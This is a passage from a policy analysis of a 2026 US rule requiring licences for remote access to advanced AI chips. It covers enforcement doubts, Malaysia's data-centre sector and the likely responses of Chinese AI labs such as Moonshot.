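A similar dispute arose in the spring over chips sold to the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese groups. When BIS confirmed on 31 May that such sales needed a licence, Trump administration officials disputed whether the rules had ever had a gap, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). Companies that bought or rented in good faith have reason to worry when officials say a newly stated requirement already applied.

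### The government's reasons and its haste

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) argues that people can use remote computing to train and run models that support military and intelligence work, such as developing weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage, stealing algorithms and spreading disinformation. It also argues for consistency, since Chinese companies could rent chips abroad that they could not buy. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule's aim as bringing controls on remote access into line with those on physical shipments.

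The consistency argument is sound but omits Egan and Heim's point that a provider can cut off a rental, while nobody can recall a chip. A licensing system can keep some of that advantage by approving rentals on conditions and withdrawing approval if the tenant breaks them. Whether it does largely depends on how often BIS approves applications, and BIS had published no record of its decisions by early December.

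According to the same press release, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, which is unusual for an agency to announce about its own regulation. The Commerce Department was under pressure at the time. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the rule could help the department answer its critics. Johnson notes that the rule came days after Jensen Huang stepped down as Nvidia's chief executive amid reports about his ties to Alice Huang of Megaspeed. These circumstances don't make the rule wrong, but they may explain why some of its basic terms are unclear.

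Commerce used powers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to put the rule into force without first asking for comments. Companies can comment afterwards, but the comment period ends 29 days before existing services need their licences. A provider in Johor therefore has to prepare an application before BIS has said how it adds up customers or what it expects a provider to find out about the customers' owners.

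### Doubts about enforcement

BIS can see who applies for licences and can ask Nvidia for its sales records, but it cannot see who logs in to a cluster in Malaysia. It can discover a concealed tenant only through an inspection, an informant or a discrepancy in paperwork. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) questions the agency's capacity to do this, its choice of countries and the cost to companies. The slow progress of the Megaspeed investigation gives some support to the doubt about capacity.

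The rule relies partly on pressuring other governments to stop evasion. Commerce says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips or a lower status in the US export control system. It may also put foreign companies on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them. These threats are serious for a country with billions of dollars in half-built data centres. But a chip licence requirement for a whole country would hurt honest providers as well as the one that hid a Chinese customer.

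Commercial pressure may influence providers more than inspections do. Nvidia's quota, its reported suspension of server shipments to four South-East Asian countries and the refusal of chip sellers to supply neoclouds with Chinese tenants all affect providers immediately, whatever BIS does. Private companies can also set much stricter limits than the law. A neocloud that rents 50 H100s to a Chinese university is far below the threshold for that customer, but its supplier may still cut it off. That gives small Chinese customers, whom the rule largely does not affect, a new reason to rent under another name.

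### Malaysia's response

Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 18 November that data centres there should comply with the American rules, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that his ministry was asking American officials about licensing and about data centre services to third parties, that is, to tenants and subtenants. The ministry would inform all 117 approved data centre projects once Washington had officially communicated the requirements. The next day, The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reported calls within Malaysia for clearer guidance and support for companies.

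Johari said that Malaysia had received no evidence of tenants re-exporting chips in violation of US rules, and that it would need the shipping manifests before it could act. "We cannot simply accuse," he said. Manifests would help with smuggling but not with finding a hidden tenant, who can use the chips remotely without moving them.

Malaysia has a lot at stake. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that data centres and cloud computing accounted for RM123.5 billion of approved investment in the first nine months of 2026, or 35.2% of the national total. Only 55 of the 117 approved data centres were operating in November, according to figures published with Tan's article, so lenders and investors can still back out of many of the others.

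On 13 November, before the rule existed, Teoh (2026) reported in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* that bankers had stopped about half of all financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres. Investors were then reacting to the smuggling investigation and the expectation of new controls, so section 744.24 does not explain the whole slowdown. On 17 November, the first full day after the rule's text came out, shares in the contractor MN Holdings fell by as much as 19.35%, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026).

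Samuel Tan, a property consultant in Johor, told Mustaffa that investors had become more selective but had not left, and that projects dependent on Chinese customers could have trouble raising funds. A source in Shanghai who used to manage a Malaysian project thought that up to half of the signed future capacity in South-East Asia "may not happen". The source said operators often reserve electricity years ahead to fix the price, and set half of it aside for Chinese clients. Some of that capacity was only an option on a power supply, so losing half of it wouldn't necessarily leave half the data centres unbuilt. Data centres with existing customers and a wider range of services seem less exposed.

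AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule. For comparison, Datasection's two contracts together came to about $1.2 billion. The SemiAnalysis total combines cancellations with delays, though a delay may last only a few weeks while a provider applies for a licence.

American companies may gain some of the business, because they are exempt from the five-country licence and can keep sending chips to Johor while a Malaysian competitor waits for approval. But they are not exempt from section 744.24, so an American cloud provider in Johor still needs a licence to supply a large Chinese customer.

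### What Chinese AI companies may do

The $150 million deal in Indonesia that Moonshot dropped in the week of the rule would have been far above the threshold. At the Osaka price, that sum would rent about 5,500 Blackwell chips for a year. If the deal covered that many chips and they were B200s, their total rating would have been more than 16 times the threshold.

Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas chips, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This is the most specific forecast of the rule's effect on a Chinese developer, but it assumes a total loss of overseas access. Moonshot could still rent smaller clusters abroad or find a provider with a licence, and it would still have whatever chips it can use in China. It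 also has some reason to stress the harm, whether to explain future delays to investors or to argue for relief.

SemiAnalysis expects Chinese labs to move training into China and run their finished models overseas. This would fit the threshold, because a company can serve users from many modest clusters that don't need to be linked. How much training could move depends on the chips available in China. SemiAnalysis says that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have already reached the country. A rack of 72 Blackwell chips draws roughly 130 kilowatts, so at that rate 1.5 gigawatts would power over 800,000 chips, more than three times the 240,000 that US officials allege the network around Alice Huang diverted. If the estimate is roughly right, losing the overseas clusters would be a smaller setback for China's AI industry than for a company like Moonshot that had planned to rent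 them. Losing them would also make smuggled chips more valuable, because a lab that can't rent a large cluster abroad has more reason to pay for one at home.
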